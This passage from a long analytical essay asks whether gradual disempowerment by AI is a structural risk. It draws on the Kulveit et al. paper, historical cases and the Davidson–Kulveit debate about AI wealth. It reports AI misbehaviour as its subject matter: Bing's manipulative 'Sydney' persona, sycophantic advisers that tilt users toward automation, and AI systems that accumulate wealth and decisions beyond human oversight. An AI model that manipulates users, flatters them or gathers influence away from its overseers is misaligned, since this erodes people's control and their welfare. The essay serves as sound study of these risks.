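In the 2025 preprint, Kulveit et al. support this reasoning with Dafoe's 2015 article. They summarise it as arguing that economic and military competition constrains what happens on a large scale, even if everyone can make uncompetitive choices for a while. This is close to the assumption behind the one-actor test.

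A state is harder to classify because, unlike an insurer, it can ban some uses of AI, tax others and keep foreign companies out. Its citizens also can't leave as easily as an insurer's customers can. Suppose a country produces 10 percent of the world's output. It keeps human officials and limits AI, so its economy grows by 2 percent a year while the rest of the world grows by 5 percent. Its share of world output falls to about 5 percent after 25 years and 2.5 percent after 50. By then its people are 2.7 times as rich as they were at the start, if the population hasn't changed, and they still control their government.

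The policy has worked for people in the countries that hold back. But Kulveit and his co-authors warn that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may be in the states whose people have the least influence. The risk to humanity as a whole then stays about the same, at least if the powerful states never hold back themselves and eventually interfere with the countries that do. If they never interfered, a tenth of the world might keep its influence, and it would be an exaggeration to say that humanity had lost control.

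One state's restraint also doesn't remove other governments' reasons to automate. Some of those reasons come from rivalry, but Kulveit and his co-authors name two others: AI could run an administration more cheaply, and it would give rulers more control.

The third change is to make one AI system perfectly obedient. Suppose a finance ministry uses AI to decide which taxpayers to investigate, and engineers ensure it always follows its instructions. The ministry still needs fewer officials, and the state still relies less on its citizens. Kulveit and his co-authors say society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows its instructions.

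Obedient AI might even make matters worse. Officials sometimes refuse orders or build up independent power, which limits what a government can do. Controlled AI systems would do neither, which is one reason Kulveit and his co-authors expect governments to want them. A ministry that trusted its AI completely could dismiss its remaining officials sooner.

So changing one ordinary firm or one AI system leaves the risk about the same, and changing one ordinary state probably does too. The result might be different for a firm or state that controlled most of the world's AI.

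### No malice, no malfunction, and effects in both directions

Gradual disempowerment also has the other features that Zwetsloot and Dafoe associated with structural risk. It doesn't require malice. Kulveit and his co-authors say it could happen simply because people and institutions follow their own incentives. For example, AI companies already have a financial reason to oppose some regulation, and some people have a personal reason to reduce the stigma against relationships with AI.

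Some participants might still behave badly. Kulveit and his co-authors mention the tobacco industry's long campaign to influence policy and public attitudes, and an AI company could do the same. This wouldn't disqualify gradual disempowerment as a structural risk, because the harm could also happen without malice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that people could bring about outcomes such as the erosion of privacy maliciously as well.

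The harm can also occur when every AI system works as intended. The insurer's AI processes claims correctly and the ministry's AI finds tax evaders, but their success gives everyone less reason to need people.

The effects run in both directions too. AI changes the environment when it takes over work and governments come to depend on taxes from AI profits, and the environment changes AI when competition leads companies to give their systems more authority and less supervision. Culture provides an example of both. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted a volatile and manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Kulveit and his co-authors report that a few lines of prompting can produce similar behaviour in other companies' models, including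 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They consider the harm small, but without anyone planning it, an AI system had changed human culture, which then changed other AI systems.

### Structural risks that leave people in charge

Many structural risks are not cases of gradual disempowerment. In the nuclear example, AI makes leaders afraid that they will lose their missiles if they wait. They may be under terrible pressure to launch, but they can still prevent a launch by refusing to order it, whereas disempowered people can't change the outcome by refusing.

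Shah and colleagues mention that the leaders of the United States and China affirmed in 2024 the need for human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. If a government abandoned that position because it feared having too little time to respond, strategic instability would have reduced people's influence. It would then have contributed to gradual disempowerment, but the two would still be different structural risks.

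The DeepMind paper's list of structural risks has clearer examples that don't require people to lose control. One is that people may lose their sense of achievement as AI does more of their work. Someone could feel this loss and still vote in an election that decides who governs. Another is that AI systems might be conscious, which would raise questions about how we should treat them, but people could treat them terribly while remaining in control.

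### Could a few leaders stop it together?

Suppose five companies supply all the most capable AI, each with a fifth of the market. If one stops, the other four take its customers and little changes, but if all five stop, firms and governments can't keep replacing people with ever better systems. The five chief executives might then be able to halt the process by agreeing to stop, which seems to conflict with describing it as a risk that no one can control.

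The case still meets the one-actor test, because no single company can do much. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also expected that joint action could reduce structural risks. They end their article with two examples of nations containing the destabilising effects of new technology, "at least for a while". These are the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 and the United States left in 2002. If a danger that two governments could reduce together can be structural, a danger that five companies could stop together can be too.

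An agreement among the five might not last either. Kulveit and his co-authors point out that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. A sixth company could also enter the market. And if four had already agreed to stop, the fifth could make a large difference alone, as the last careless developer could in the race discussed earlier.

The answer changes if all five companies are in one country, because its government could then stop them with a single law. The 2019 article leaves open whether a government is one agent, but if Uber counts as one in the Tempe crash, a government should too, for consistency. The risk would then not be structural by the 2019 criterion, as long as that government could remove most of it. It might still be structural under Shah and colleagues' definition, which refers to changing "one person's behaviour", because passing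 a law usually takes many people.

Someone who thinks gradual disempowerment is always structural could object that if a government can still stop the process, people haven't been disempowered yet, because some of them still have a great deal of influence. On this view, once the loss is complete, no person or government can reverse it, so changing any one of them makes no difference and the risk meets the test for being structural.

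This defence is too broad, because it would also make a sudden takeover by a misaligned AI structural, since no single person could change anything afterwards. The test can distinguish between risks only if we apply it while people can still act. The answer may then depend on when we apply it. For example, a government that hosts every major AI company may be able to stop the process this year, but not after other countries have built their own.

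*Why do we need social singularity?* suggests why discussions of gradual disempowerment rarely consider this possibility. It argues that gradual scenarios assume, sometimes without saying so, that AI progress continues without interruption. That assumption rules out a government stopping AI progress.

The process in the 2025 paper, in which many firms and states compete, meets the definition of a structural risk. A version that depends on one supplier or one government may not, even if people lose their influence just as slowly.

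### Many slightly misaligned systems

Another difficult case involves AI systems that each have a small fault. Suppose a thousand organisations of the same size consult AI advisers about which decisions to automate. Competition alone would lead each organisation to hand over 3 percent of its remaining human decisions every year. The advisers lean slightly towards automation, and their advice raises the rate to 5 percent. These figures are invented, but they help to separate the effect of competition from the effect of the advisers' fault.

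| What changes | Decisions still made by people after 30 years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.46% |
| One adviser loses its bias | 21.48% |
| Every adviser loses its bias | 40% |
| Competition ends, but the bias remains | 55% |

Correcting one adviser has almost no effect, so the case meets the one-actor test. But correcting all of them nearly doubles the number of decisions that people keep, so misalignment is also an important cause.

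Shah and colleagues treat misalignment as a property of the AI system itself, so researchers can in principle find it by examining the model. This distinguishes it from structural risk, which researchers can find only by looking at how people use the system and what surrounds it. An engineer could discover an AI adviser's bias by examining that adviser, but this would not show her that a thousand organisations were gradually handing over their decisions.

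Even a small bias counts as misalignment under their definition. Although they say that a misaligned system causes harm "knowingly", they include biases that a model has learned but can't put into words. One of their examples is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In the experiment they describe, a model's assessment of an argument agreed with the user's stated opinion 80 percent of the time. If a manager already wanted to automate a department, a sycophantic adviser would strongly endorse the idea.

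The example is therefore both misalignment and structural risk. Shah and colleagues allow this because their risk areas overlap. In a footnote on "multi-multi alignment", they class most harms from its failure as primarily structural. This applies more directly to the table's third row than to its first, because in the third row each adviser serves its own client faithfully, yet people still lose 60 percent of their decisions because the clients are competing. The footnote doesn't cover how to classify cases that combine such competition with faults in the systems themselves.

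It is also unclear what counts as one system. If all thousand advisers are copies of the same model, its developer could correct them all at once by retraining the model. That would reduce the share of decisions people lose from about 79 to 60 percent, a substantial improvement for one company to make, though most of the loss would remain.

*Gradual disempowerment*, the 80,000 Hours profile, describes a version in which the fault is even harder to locate. AI systems follow human directions but pursue measures of success that don't quite match what is good for people. For example, a media company's AI might produce addictive programmes. If the company wants people to keep watching, the AI is doing what the company wants. The programmes would be evidence of misalignment if the company wanted satisfied viewers and used watching time as a rough measure, but an outsider might not be able to tell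 the two cases apart.

### Where current frameworks put it

Several recent frameworks classify gradual disempowerment, or something very like it, as a structural or systemic risk. The reasons differ, and some have little to do with the one-actor test.

Shah and colleagues list gradual disempowerment as a structural risk without explaining why. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of the online textbook AI Safety Atlas, gives a general reason. It sorts risks by responsibility to identify where people could intervene. Its systemic risks, which include political and economic disempowerment, arise when AI becomes part of complex social systems "in ways that gradually undermine human agency". These risks don't require any single AI system to behave badly, and responsibility for them is spread across many actors.

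That is a good reason to put gradual disempowerment in the chapter's systemic category, but the category isn't the same as structural risk in the 2019 sense. Zwetsloot and Dafoe put competitive pressure at the centre of their account, whereas the chapter treats race dynamics separately, as a "risk amplifier" that makes misuse, misalignment and systemic risks more likely and more severe. The chapter's contents also have no separate heading for gradual disempowerment, and instead divide slow systemic risks into the erosion of shared knowledge, power concentration, mass unemployment, the locking-in of values, and enfeeblement, meaning that people lose abilities because they depend on AI.

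Gradual disempowerment also fits the systemic category in the International AI Safety Report 2026, because it could hardly happen without widespread deployment of AI. But that category can include risks that one company could mostly remove, such as the one from the banks' faulty model.

Researchers at MIT classify risks differently in the AI Risk Repository, which collects risks from other people's work. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, they ask whether people or AI systems cause a risk, whether it emerges during development or deployment, and whether anyone intends the outcome. By these criteria, gradual disempowerment would be an unintended risk that emerges mainly during deployment. Its cause is harder to classify, because people choose to hand over control and AI systems then exercise it. Many of the more than 1,600 risks the researchers analysed don't fit neatly into one category,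 according to the chapter.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* comes closest to giving an argument. Its author, Ze Shen Chin, compares six catastrophic risks on seven dimensions. He rates gradual loss of control as non-linear, meaning that feedback and interactions can give small causes large effects, and says people often describe such risks as structural.

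However, non-linearity and the one-actor test can give opposite results. In one of Chin's examples, a small disruption in a supply chain sets off a series of failures. If a single warehouse manager could have prevented the disruption, changing that person's behaviour might have avoided all the failures.

Two other sources treat gradual disempowerment more as a risk of its own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* discusses it separately, alongside organisational failure and competition between developers, on the grounds that people might lose control through accumulated dependence, without any decisive incident.

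80,000 Hours gives gradual disempowerment its own profile because it could happen even if developers prevent AI from seeking power or scheming. That is a reason to separate it from AI takeover, but not from structural risk, a term that doesn't appear in the profile. The organisation's aim of showing people which problems they could work on may also explain the choice. It thinks this one may suit people with a background in history, economics or political science, as well as machine learning. It acknowledges that people disagree about how the problem relates to other AI alignment concerns.

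### How much does the classification tell us?

A sceptic could accept that gradual disempowerment is a structural risk and still find the classification uninteresting, because it doesn't tell a government what to do about it. Shah and colleagues count addictive companions, stable dictatorships and deniable military attacks among structural risks, and say that each risk often needs "a bespoke approach".

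This is a strong objection to definitions as broad as Kilian's. Meeting the one-actor test is more informative because it rules out some remedies. A company can't solve the problem by keeping its human managers, nor can engineers by perfecting one model. People would have to change the behavior of many firms and states, or the incentives behind it.

The test doesn't identify which incentives to change. If two nuclear powers agreed not to track each other's submarines, both would have less reason to strike first, but their governments could still stop needing their citizens even if both fully kept the agreement.

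## Is competition the whole cause, or does the loss of human usefulness work on its own?

In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's longer examples, people do harmful things because of what their rivals might do. Kulveit and his co-authors also describe a great deal of competition, but they add implicit alignment, the idea that institutions look after people partly because they need them. Any claim that the 2025 thesis is new depends mostly on whether losing that need could disempower people even without rivals. If it could, the thesis includes a cause that the 2019 article lacks. Otherwise, the thesis looks more like a new account of an old cause.

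The two causes are hard to separate because the same technology would bring both. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that, without a central authority, states build up their own strength because they can't rely on anyone's help. It suggests that the ability to automate labour could become the source of economic competitiveness. A government that automates to keep up with its rivals also stops needing its citizens.

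It helps to consider each cause with and without the other:

| | Institutions need human labour | Institutions don't need human labour |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Europe in 1914: governments hurry to mobilise, and depend on millions of soldiers and workers | AI does nearly all the work, and firms and states that keep people fall behind |
| No rivals | A world government that still taxes, employs and recruits its citizens | A world government whose AI systems do all the work, including policing |

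Rivalry was intense in 1914, but governments needed people more than ever. On the railway account, the rivalry helped to cause a catastrophe. But it didn't make people powerless. In Petrograd in early 1917, soldiers ordered to fire on crowds joined them instead, and the tsar abdicated within days. Competition can therefore kill millions of people without depriving the rest of the power to bring down a government.

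The top right cell is the usual picture of gradual disempowerment. It has both competition and the loss of human usefulness, so we can't tell from this cell alone which one causes the harm. The bottom right cell is more informative because humans lose their usefulness there without any competition.

Invented numbers can show what each cause contributes. A government spends 10 units a year on each citizen's health and schooling. While it needs workers, this spending eventually brings in 15 units of tax, so the government gains 5 and has a reason to spend the money even if it cares about nobody. After AI takes over the work, the same spending brings in only 1 unit, and the government loses 9.

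A government loses 9 units a year on each citizen whether or not it has rivals, but rivals affect whether it can afford the loss. With 100 million citizens, the cost is 900 million units a year. A rival that spends this sum on weapons or data centres instead will eventually be stronger. A government without rivals can keep paying for as long as it wants.

In this example, the loss of usefulness removes a reason to look after people, and governments that look after them for any other reason are at a competitive disadvantage. Influence is slightly different from spending, because letting people vote costs a state very little. But voters can remove rulers from office, which gives rulers a reason to restrict voting even if no other country exists.

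### Would people keep their influence under one world government?

Wendt (2003) argues in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* that states will eventually give way to a world state, which would have no rivals. He defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He thinks that individuals and groups struggle for recognition, and that war tends to become more destructive without an authority above states. In his account, these pressures lead through five stages to a world state. A world state can serve as a test case even if it isn't inevitable.

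There are good reasons to think people could keep their influence in such a state. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe responded to a famous remark that technology merely opens a door and doesn't force us to do anything, saying that military and economic competition "forces us through". Without rivals, people could consider a technology and decide not to adopt it.

A world government could, for example, keep human judges even if AI judges were cheaper. If it regretted automating its tax offices, it could spend a decade rebuilding them without worrying that an enemy would exploit the delay. Its citizens might have no economic value, but nobody except perhaps the people in office would gain by taking away their votes.

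Retired people also have a lot of political influence in most democracies, even though society doesn't need their work. Politicians are often afraid to cut their pensions. The comparison isn't perfect, because retired people live among workers who expect to retire one day, and the government still needs those workers. But it suggests that custom and voting rights can protect people after they stop working.

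However, institutions have reasons to replace people with AI even when they face no competition. A world government with no rivals could still want cheaper administration, officials that never refuse an order, and new regulations that take effect almost instantly.

Ordinary people also have reasons to use AI that don't involve competition. Many can't find as much patience and affection as they would like from other people, and an AI friend can supply both. Kulveit and his co-authors also expect network effects, which make a technology harder to avoid as more people use it. If most public discussion passed through AI systems, people who refused to use them would lose touch with it. "Gradual Disempowerment" compares this to needing a lawyer to deal with the legal system.

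Lost influence would also be harder to recover under a world government. People have sometimes used revolution as a last resort, but a government with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect. Its citizens couldn't move to a freer country, or point to one as evidence that life could be different. Rivalry between states can protect people, because a state that treats skilled workers badly may lose them to another.

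Rulers without foreign rivals would still have rivals at home. *War Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems*, a theoretical analysis of how states form, describes a constant competition inside states that leads rulers to maximise their resources, however much foreign competition they face. A world president, for example, would still have to worry about ministers and generals. If AI made citizens useless to all of them, none would have much reason to spend resources on keeping the public's support.

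A defender of the 2019 idea could fairly reply that this is still competition, but within one palace instead of between countries. To remove competition, we have to imagine a ruler whom nobody can challenge, or a contented population that hands over decisions because it is convenient. People could lose their influence in both cases, but it is less clear that they would, because an unchallenged ruler might be generous and a contented population might change its mind.

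The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson offer another way to think about a country without foreign rivals. Their model in *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* concerns the balance of power between a state and its own society. The state stays weak if society starts out much stronger, and becomes despotic if the state starts out much stronger. If they are evenly matched, each has more reason to invest in its own strength to keep up with the other. The result is an "inclusive" state, which is the most capable of the three and faces an equally powerful society.

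We can apply the model's reasoning to AI, although the model isn't about AI. Suppose AI lets a government collect taxes and keep order without its citizens' help, while doing much less for unions and local associations. The state and society would no longer be evenly matched, and society might stop trying to keep up. If AI helped citizens organise as much as it helped the government, the balance might survive. Neither outcome requires a foreign rival.

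The loss of human usefulness seems to be a separate cause from competition, but a weaker one when it acts alone. It removes a protection, and something else still has to cause the harm, which could be competition, a wish to save money, a ruler's fear of losing office, or convenience. Even a well-meaning government may have to give in to competitive pressure if it has strong rivals. If it has none, much depends on who is in charge and whether anyone can replace them.

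If we count the world government as a single actor, and it could restore people's influence by changing its policy, the case fails the one-actor test. The example that best isolates the loss of human usefulness as a cause would then not be a structural risk by the 2019 criterion.

Another example meets the criterion without competition. Imagine a hundred countries of equal size that leave one another alone. Each automates to save money, and its government then gradually stops listening to its citizens. If one country changes course, the citizens of the other 99 are no better off, so the risk stays about the same. The loss of human usefulness can explain why so many countries went the same way, while rivalry can't, because there was none.

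### War, taxes and political rights

The historical argument that rulers depend on their people starts with Charles Tilly's book on European states from 990 to 1990. Rulers needed money and soldiers for their wars, and people who supplied them could ask for something in return. Kulveit and his co-authors draw on this history, and also cite the political scientist Margaret Levi for the claim that even tax collection relies on most people complying voluntarily.

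But in Tilly's history, rulers needed people largely because war with rivals required taxes and soldiers. Competition and dependence were present together, so we can't use this history to find out what dependence does by itself.

The same problem affects a more recent example. Kulveit and his co-authors say that South Korea and Taiwan became democracies after two generations partly because their authoritarian governments had to invest in education and the rule of law. Both governments also faced a hostile neighbour throughout. They may have educated their people because they needed good workers, because they needed to survive, or because the two needs were inseparable.

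Some scholars doubt that foreign competition had such a general effect. *War Interaction Capacity and the Structures of State Systems* questions Tilly's claim that rivalry made rulers extract more resources, since rulers may have wanted as much as they could get anyway. In its analysis, competition can speed up centralisation only where states already have reasons to prefer direct rule. Under other conditions, competition produces larger, more decentralised empires.

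If Tilly is even partly right, competition used to help ordinary people because rulers couldn't win without them. The same competition could harm people if rulers came to depend on machines instead. Its effect on people therefore depends on whether they are useful, so looking only at how much competition there is would be misleading.

*Anarchy as Architect* explicitly connects competition to human welfare by examining how competition shapes the way states treat people. "Anarchy" in the title means the absence of any authority above states, not disorder. Dafoe, one of the two people who proposed the structural perspective, wrote the paper with Morgan MacInnes and Ben Garfinkel. It appeared in the December 2024 issue of International Studies Quarterly.

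Kulveit and his co-authors summarize an article by MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe as arguing that competitive pressures strongly influence how far states support human flourishing. A technology that seems beneficial can make people worse off if it helps unequal societies compete. In the article's words, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people."

Suppose that an equal society has a strength of 100 because its citizens work willingly, while an unequal one has only 80. Automation then adds 100 units of output to each. The equal society spends 40 of them on its citizens and 60 on its own power, while the unequal one spends all 100 on power. Their strengths are now 160 and 180, so the equal society has a reason to copy the unequal one.

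In this example, competition selects the winner, but the value of willing workers determines which kind of society wins. Before automation, their effort put the equal society ahead. Afterwards, it still contributes the same 20 extra units, but that no longer makes up for the resources needed to treat people well. Both causes are therefore needed to explain the change.

The article also connects the two ideas. The 2025 preprint doesn't cite Zwetsloot and Dafoe, but it cites several other works that Dafoe wrote or co-wrote, including this article. Readers could easily miss the connection because the preprint refers to the article as "MacInnes et al." and its entry for the article doesn't include Dafoe's name.

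*Anarchy as Architect* supports the half of the 2025 thesis about competition better than the half about the loss of human usefulness. Its reasoning explains why a state under pressure would copy a harmful way of organising society. It doesn't explain what a state would do without that pressure, because nothing would then be "mandatory" in the paper's sense.

### States that live on oil

Oil states are the closest thing today to states that don't need their citizens. In 1987, Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani edited a book about Arab "rentier states", which get most of their income from abroad, such as from oil, instead of from taxing what their people produce. Kulveit and his co-authors take two mechanisms from this work. People who pay no tax have less reason to take part in politics, and a government with oil money can buy the loyalty of the army and powerful families.

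Oil money can make a government less dependent on its people without necessarily changing how many rivals it has. If governments with oil money were less democratic than similar governments without it, we could attribute at least some of the difference to weaker dependence.

The political scientist Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. States that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he allowed for factors such as income. He found some support for the tax mechanism and for two others. Oil money can pay for repression, and it can make a country richer without bringing the education and specialised jobs that may encourage democracy.

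Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected mainly that comparisons between countries can mislead. Several Persian Gulf states, for instance, were monarchies before anyone found oil there. So Haber and Menaldo assembled much longer historical series and tested whether individual countries became less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. They found no sign of this, and some of their results suggested that resources helped democracy.

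In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that the long series mixed two periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies controlled much of the world's oil and kept a large part of the profits. Many governments then nationalised the industry and began to collect far more of the money. Andersen and Ross found that oil wealth made transitions to democracy less likely after that change, but not before it.

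If they are right, the timing fits the dependence argument well, because under that argument oil should matter only when the government receives the money. But their finding is about whether dictatorships become democracies, so it doesn't establish that oil destroys existing democracies. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and remains one. Its citizens still work and pay taxes, though, so its example doesn't show what would happen if the state could do without them.

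No oil state has really tested what happens when a government neither needs people nor has rivals. Even the richest needs people to guard its palaces and run its ministries, and most have rivals, often dangerous neighbours. Oil wealth only makes governments less dependent on their people. The evidence from these states makes the 2025 thesis more plausible, but we can't use it to estimate how much influence people would lose after full automation.

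### Being useful doesn't guarantee influence

The Gulf states are also an awkward case for the thesis. Their economies depend heavily on migrant workers, who have almost no political influence. Employers need these workers but can easily replace any one of them, and the government can deport anyone who organises a strike. Citizens do less of the work in private companies but have more rights. Being needed seems to help people mainly if they can refuse to cooperate without losing everything.

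Research on public schools also complicates the argument. Kulveit and his co-authors suggest that states provide universal education because they depend on their citizens, and cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan among others. But in the work they cite, *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022), Paglayan argues that governments often expanded primary schooling after violent internal conflict to teach people to obey. She studied Europe and Latin America, and looked closely at Chile, where, after the 1859 civil war, the government expanded schooling more in provinces that had rebelled.

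The government still depended on people in this case, because it needed them not to rebel, even if it had no great need for their skills. Mowshowitz's objection about taxes supports this, since he thinks people's influence comes largely from their ability to refuse work or rebel. But a school that teaches obedience serves the government more than the pupils. If governments built schools mainly to teach obedience, the schools are weaker evidence that a state serves its people because they are useful.

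Which kind of dependence AI removes first also matters. If a government automated offices and factories but still relied on human soldiers, as the Russian government did in Petrograd, its citizens would lose their economic value but keep some of their power to resist. If it automated its police and army first, people could still be useful workers but be less able to object to how it treated them.

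Even in a rich democracy, people's usefulness may give them less say than the first of the six claims implies. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared what different groups of Americans wanted with what the government did on 1,779 policy questions between 1981 and 2002. When a majority disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, it generally lost. Even large majorities that wanted a change usually didn't get it.

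American firms and governments needed tens of millions of workers throughout those years. Average and affluent Americans often agree, so Gilens and Page's findings are compatible with most people getting some of what they wanted. But if average citizens had little separate influence while the economy depended on them, being useful isn't enough to give people influence. Institutions may respond to people's usefulness more by keeping them healthy, educated and reasonably satisfied than by letting them decide what happens.

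That distinction makes the loss of usefulness a greater worry for people's welfare and perhaps a smaller change in their control. If people already have little control, they have less of it to lose. But they would also be badly placed to defend their welfare through politics once employers and governments no longer had their own reasons to protect it.

### Jobs, income and delegated judgement in 2025 and 2026

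One possible early sign that institutions need people less is a fall in employment among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. More experienced workers in the same occupations hadn't seen a similar decline.

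The timing fits the spread of tools such as ChatGPT, but interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back around the same time after hiring too many people during the pandemic. The three economists tried to account for this by comparing workers within the same firm, and found that the pattern remained when they left out technology companies. They also found the declines mainly in jobs where AI tends to do the work itself rather than help a person do it. These findings make AI a more likely explanation, but the study wasn't an experiment and couldn't rule out every other cause.

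Even if AI caused the whole decline, we would learn little from it about political influence. A 24-year-old programmer who can't find a job has lost income and some bargaining power, but still has the same vote. The finding also concerns one age group in certain occupations, while the thesis is about what happens when institutions can do without nearly everyone.

Labour's share of national income, which covers everyone who works, has held steady at around 60 percent in the United States for over a century, as Kulveit and his co-authors point out. A fall to 30 percent would be a serious warning, but a small fall could have many causes, including trade and the growing power of large firms. Researchers also disagree about how to measure the share, for example when a self-employed plumber's income pays for both his work and his tools.

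Like the number of people with jobs, the share is a poor guide to who controls the government. Kulveit and his co-authors want to measure AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, along with how much money AI systems spend without supervision and what proportion of major company decisions they make. For politics, they suggest tracking how complicated laws become, since people can't easily influence laws they don't understand.

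Measures of delegation come closer to showing who decides. *Who's in Charge?* (January 2026), by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI assistant Claude. Douglas and Duvenaud also co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper. The study looked for conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's values with the assistant's, or lead the user to act against their own values. In one pattern, the assistant wrote a whole personal message to a partner or relative, and the user appeared to send it word for word.

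They found severe potential for this kind of disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations they sampled. It was more common when people asked about relationships and other personal matters, and it became more common over the period they studied. Users tended to rate these conversations higher than others.

The ratings suggest that people may give up some judgement simply because they like the result, even without competitive pressure, as when someone lets an assistant write to their sister. But the researchers studied only one company's product and mostly couldn't see what users did afterwards. They also didn't measure collective influence. People could ask an AI for advice on every personal decision and still be able to vote out their government, or they could make all their own decisions and have no influence over how their country is run.

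## Can everyone lose influence without misaligned AI or a seizure of power?

We can test whether gradual disempowerment is distinct from misaligned AI and seizures of power by supposing that AI systems do what their operators want and that nobody uses them to seize power. If humanity could still lose its influence, gradual disempowerment is a danger of its own. Otherwise, it is mainly an account of how other dangers arise.

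The fullest case against treating gradual disempowerment as a separate danger is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), rough notes that its author posted online after spending a couple of days on the paper. The author is probably Tom Davidson, because another participant in the discussion calls him Tom and 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* refers readers to an interview with Davidson on that subject.

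Davidson calls gradual disempowerment "a useful lens" on misalignment and power concentration. But he had not heard an account in which all humans, rather than most, are disempowered without misaligned AI, and which is about as plausible as a takeover by power-seeking AI or a coup by people using AI. One of the paper's co-authors objected that a risk doesn't have to be as plausible as those, only plausible enough to be worth considering. Davidson agreed and qualified his claim.

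Much of the disagreement is about whether all people, rather than most, could lose their influence this way. Davidson accepts that most people could lose theirs without anyone seizing power, if a small elite let markets and culture take their course. He thinks the outcome would resemble a power grab but the mechanism would be very different. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes a similar mechanism, in which AI that replaces labour gives society less reason to care about people and entrenches whoever already has power.

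Other writers also closely link everyone losing influence with power concentrating in a few people. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes AI-enabled power concentration as the political disempowerment of almost all humans. A forum post with the same title assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want, and lists the gradual disempowerment paper among earlier discussions of its subject. A reader of Kulveit's post introducing the paper thought the dynamics it describes were more likely to concentrate power in some humans, or in plainly misaligned AI, than to disempower everyone.

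### Would human owners keep their wealth?

Davidson expects human wages to disappear, but not income from capital. A small fraction of people own companies and other assets, and if AI systems earn nothing, all the income from an automated economy goes to human owners. If AI systems earn wages, competition could push them down to the cost of running the systems. Anyone who charged more for an AI accountant would lose business to someone running another copy for less, so the accountant would have nothing left to save. If AI systems still earned more than they needed, governments could tax that income at over 50 percent and give people the revenue.

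A critic in the discussion replied that, by the same reasoning, companies could never grow. Some companies earn more than they spend, invest the difference and gain lasting advantages, and some AI systems might too. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs, though he thought they might come close. He was also interested in the suggestion that AI systems could blur the line between consumption and investment. A system that wanted more computers for its own sake could record them as a business expense, making the spending hard to tax.

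In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit relied on Beren Millidge's 2024 essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, which the paper also cites. Millidge makes the comparison with landed aristocrats that Duvenaud later used, and explains in more detail how owners can fall behind. Before industrialisation, capital mostly meant farmland. Factories and railways were new kinds of capital with higher returns, and the people who built them overtook the landowners despite starting with much less wealth.

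An aristocrat could in theory have kept up by buying a small piece of every new business. Millidge thinks this is hard in any period of rapid change, because most of the growth comes from new firms that outsiders can't easily invest in, and some of these firms need little outside money. Landowners also knew what a field would yield and could charge a tenant farmer nearly all the surplus, but they didn't know what a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept the extra profit. Millidge expects independent AI systems to build up wealth in the same way.

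Millidge argues that even a small loss in each round of growth would eventually matter. If the original owners lose 1 percent of their share each round, they have half of it left after 69 rounds. He guesses that existing owners capture less than half of the value in practice. If they captured exactly half, they would have about 3 percent of their original share left after five rounds. But this assumes that they recover none of what they lose. If people lost 1 percent of their share each round and recovered 4 percent of the AI systems' share through taxes, their share would settle at 80 percent.

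Readers of a forum copy of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disputed its history. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and another replied that this overlooks the many families that lost their position. A third reader made the more important objection that aristocrats had to deal with industrialists and workers who wanted to enrich themselves. If AI were strongly aligned and just as competitive, an aristocracy with a given share of the capital would have the same share of industrialists and workers devoted to its interests. The comparison with aristocrats is therefore weakest in the case considered here, where AI does what its owners want.

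Access to investments is a more practical problem. A participant answering on Kulveit's behalf noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice. Another participant couldn't see how this would help AI systems overtake people, since the same rules would probably exclude AI systems too, and concluded that it favoured the few humans with access. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell treats the same problem as inequality between people. Ordinary Americans couldn't buy xAI shares directly through their retirement accounts, but the sultan of Oman could buy them. Trammell thinks that if AI also makes fortunes easier to preserve, only a global and highly progressive tax on capital could stop inequality from becoming extreme.

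Kulveit's other objection was that both property and taxation depend on the state. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does now. The participant speaking for Kulveit answered that someone who loses their savings today can still work, whereas a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. One possible remedy in Davidson's notes is for the state to give everyone a sum from AI taxes, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income without new payments each year, but would still need the state to protect their investments.

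### How fast could AI wealth overtake human wealth?

The following illustration uses invented growth rates. Independent AI systems control 1 percent of the world's wealth, and people own the rest. The AI systems' wealth grows by 20 percent a year and human wealth by 10 percent. The two are equal after t years, when:

(1.2/1.1)^t = 99, so t = ln 99 / ln(1.2/1.1), or about 53 years

| Years | AI share of wealth | Human wealth compared with the start | AI share if a tax halves its growth |
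|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | The same | 1% |
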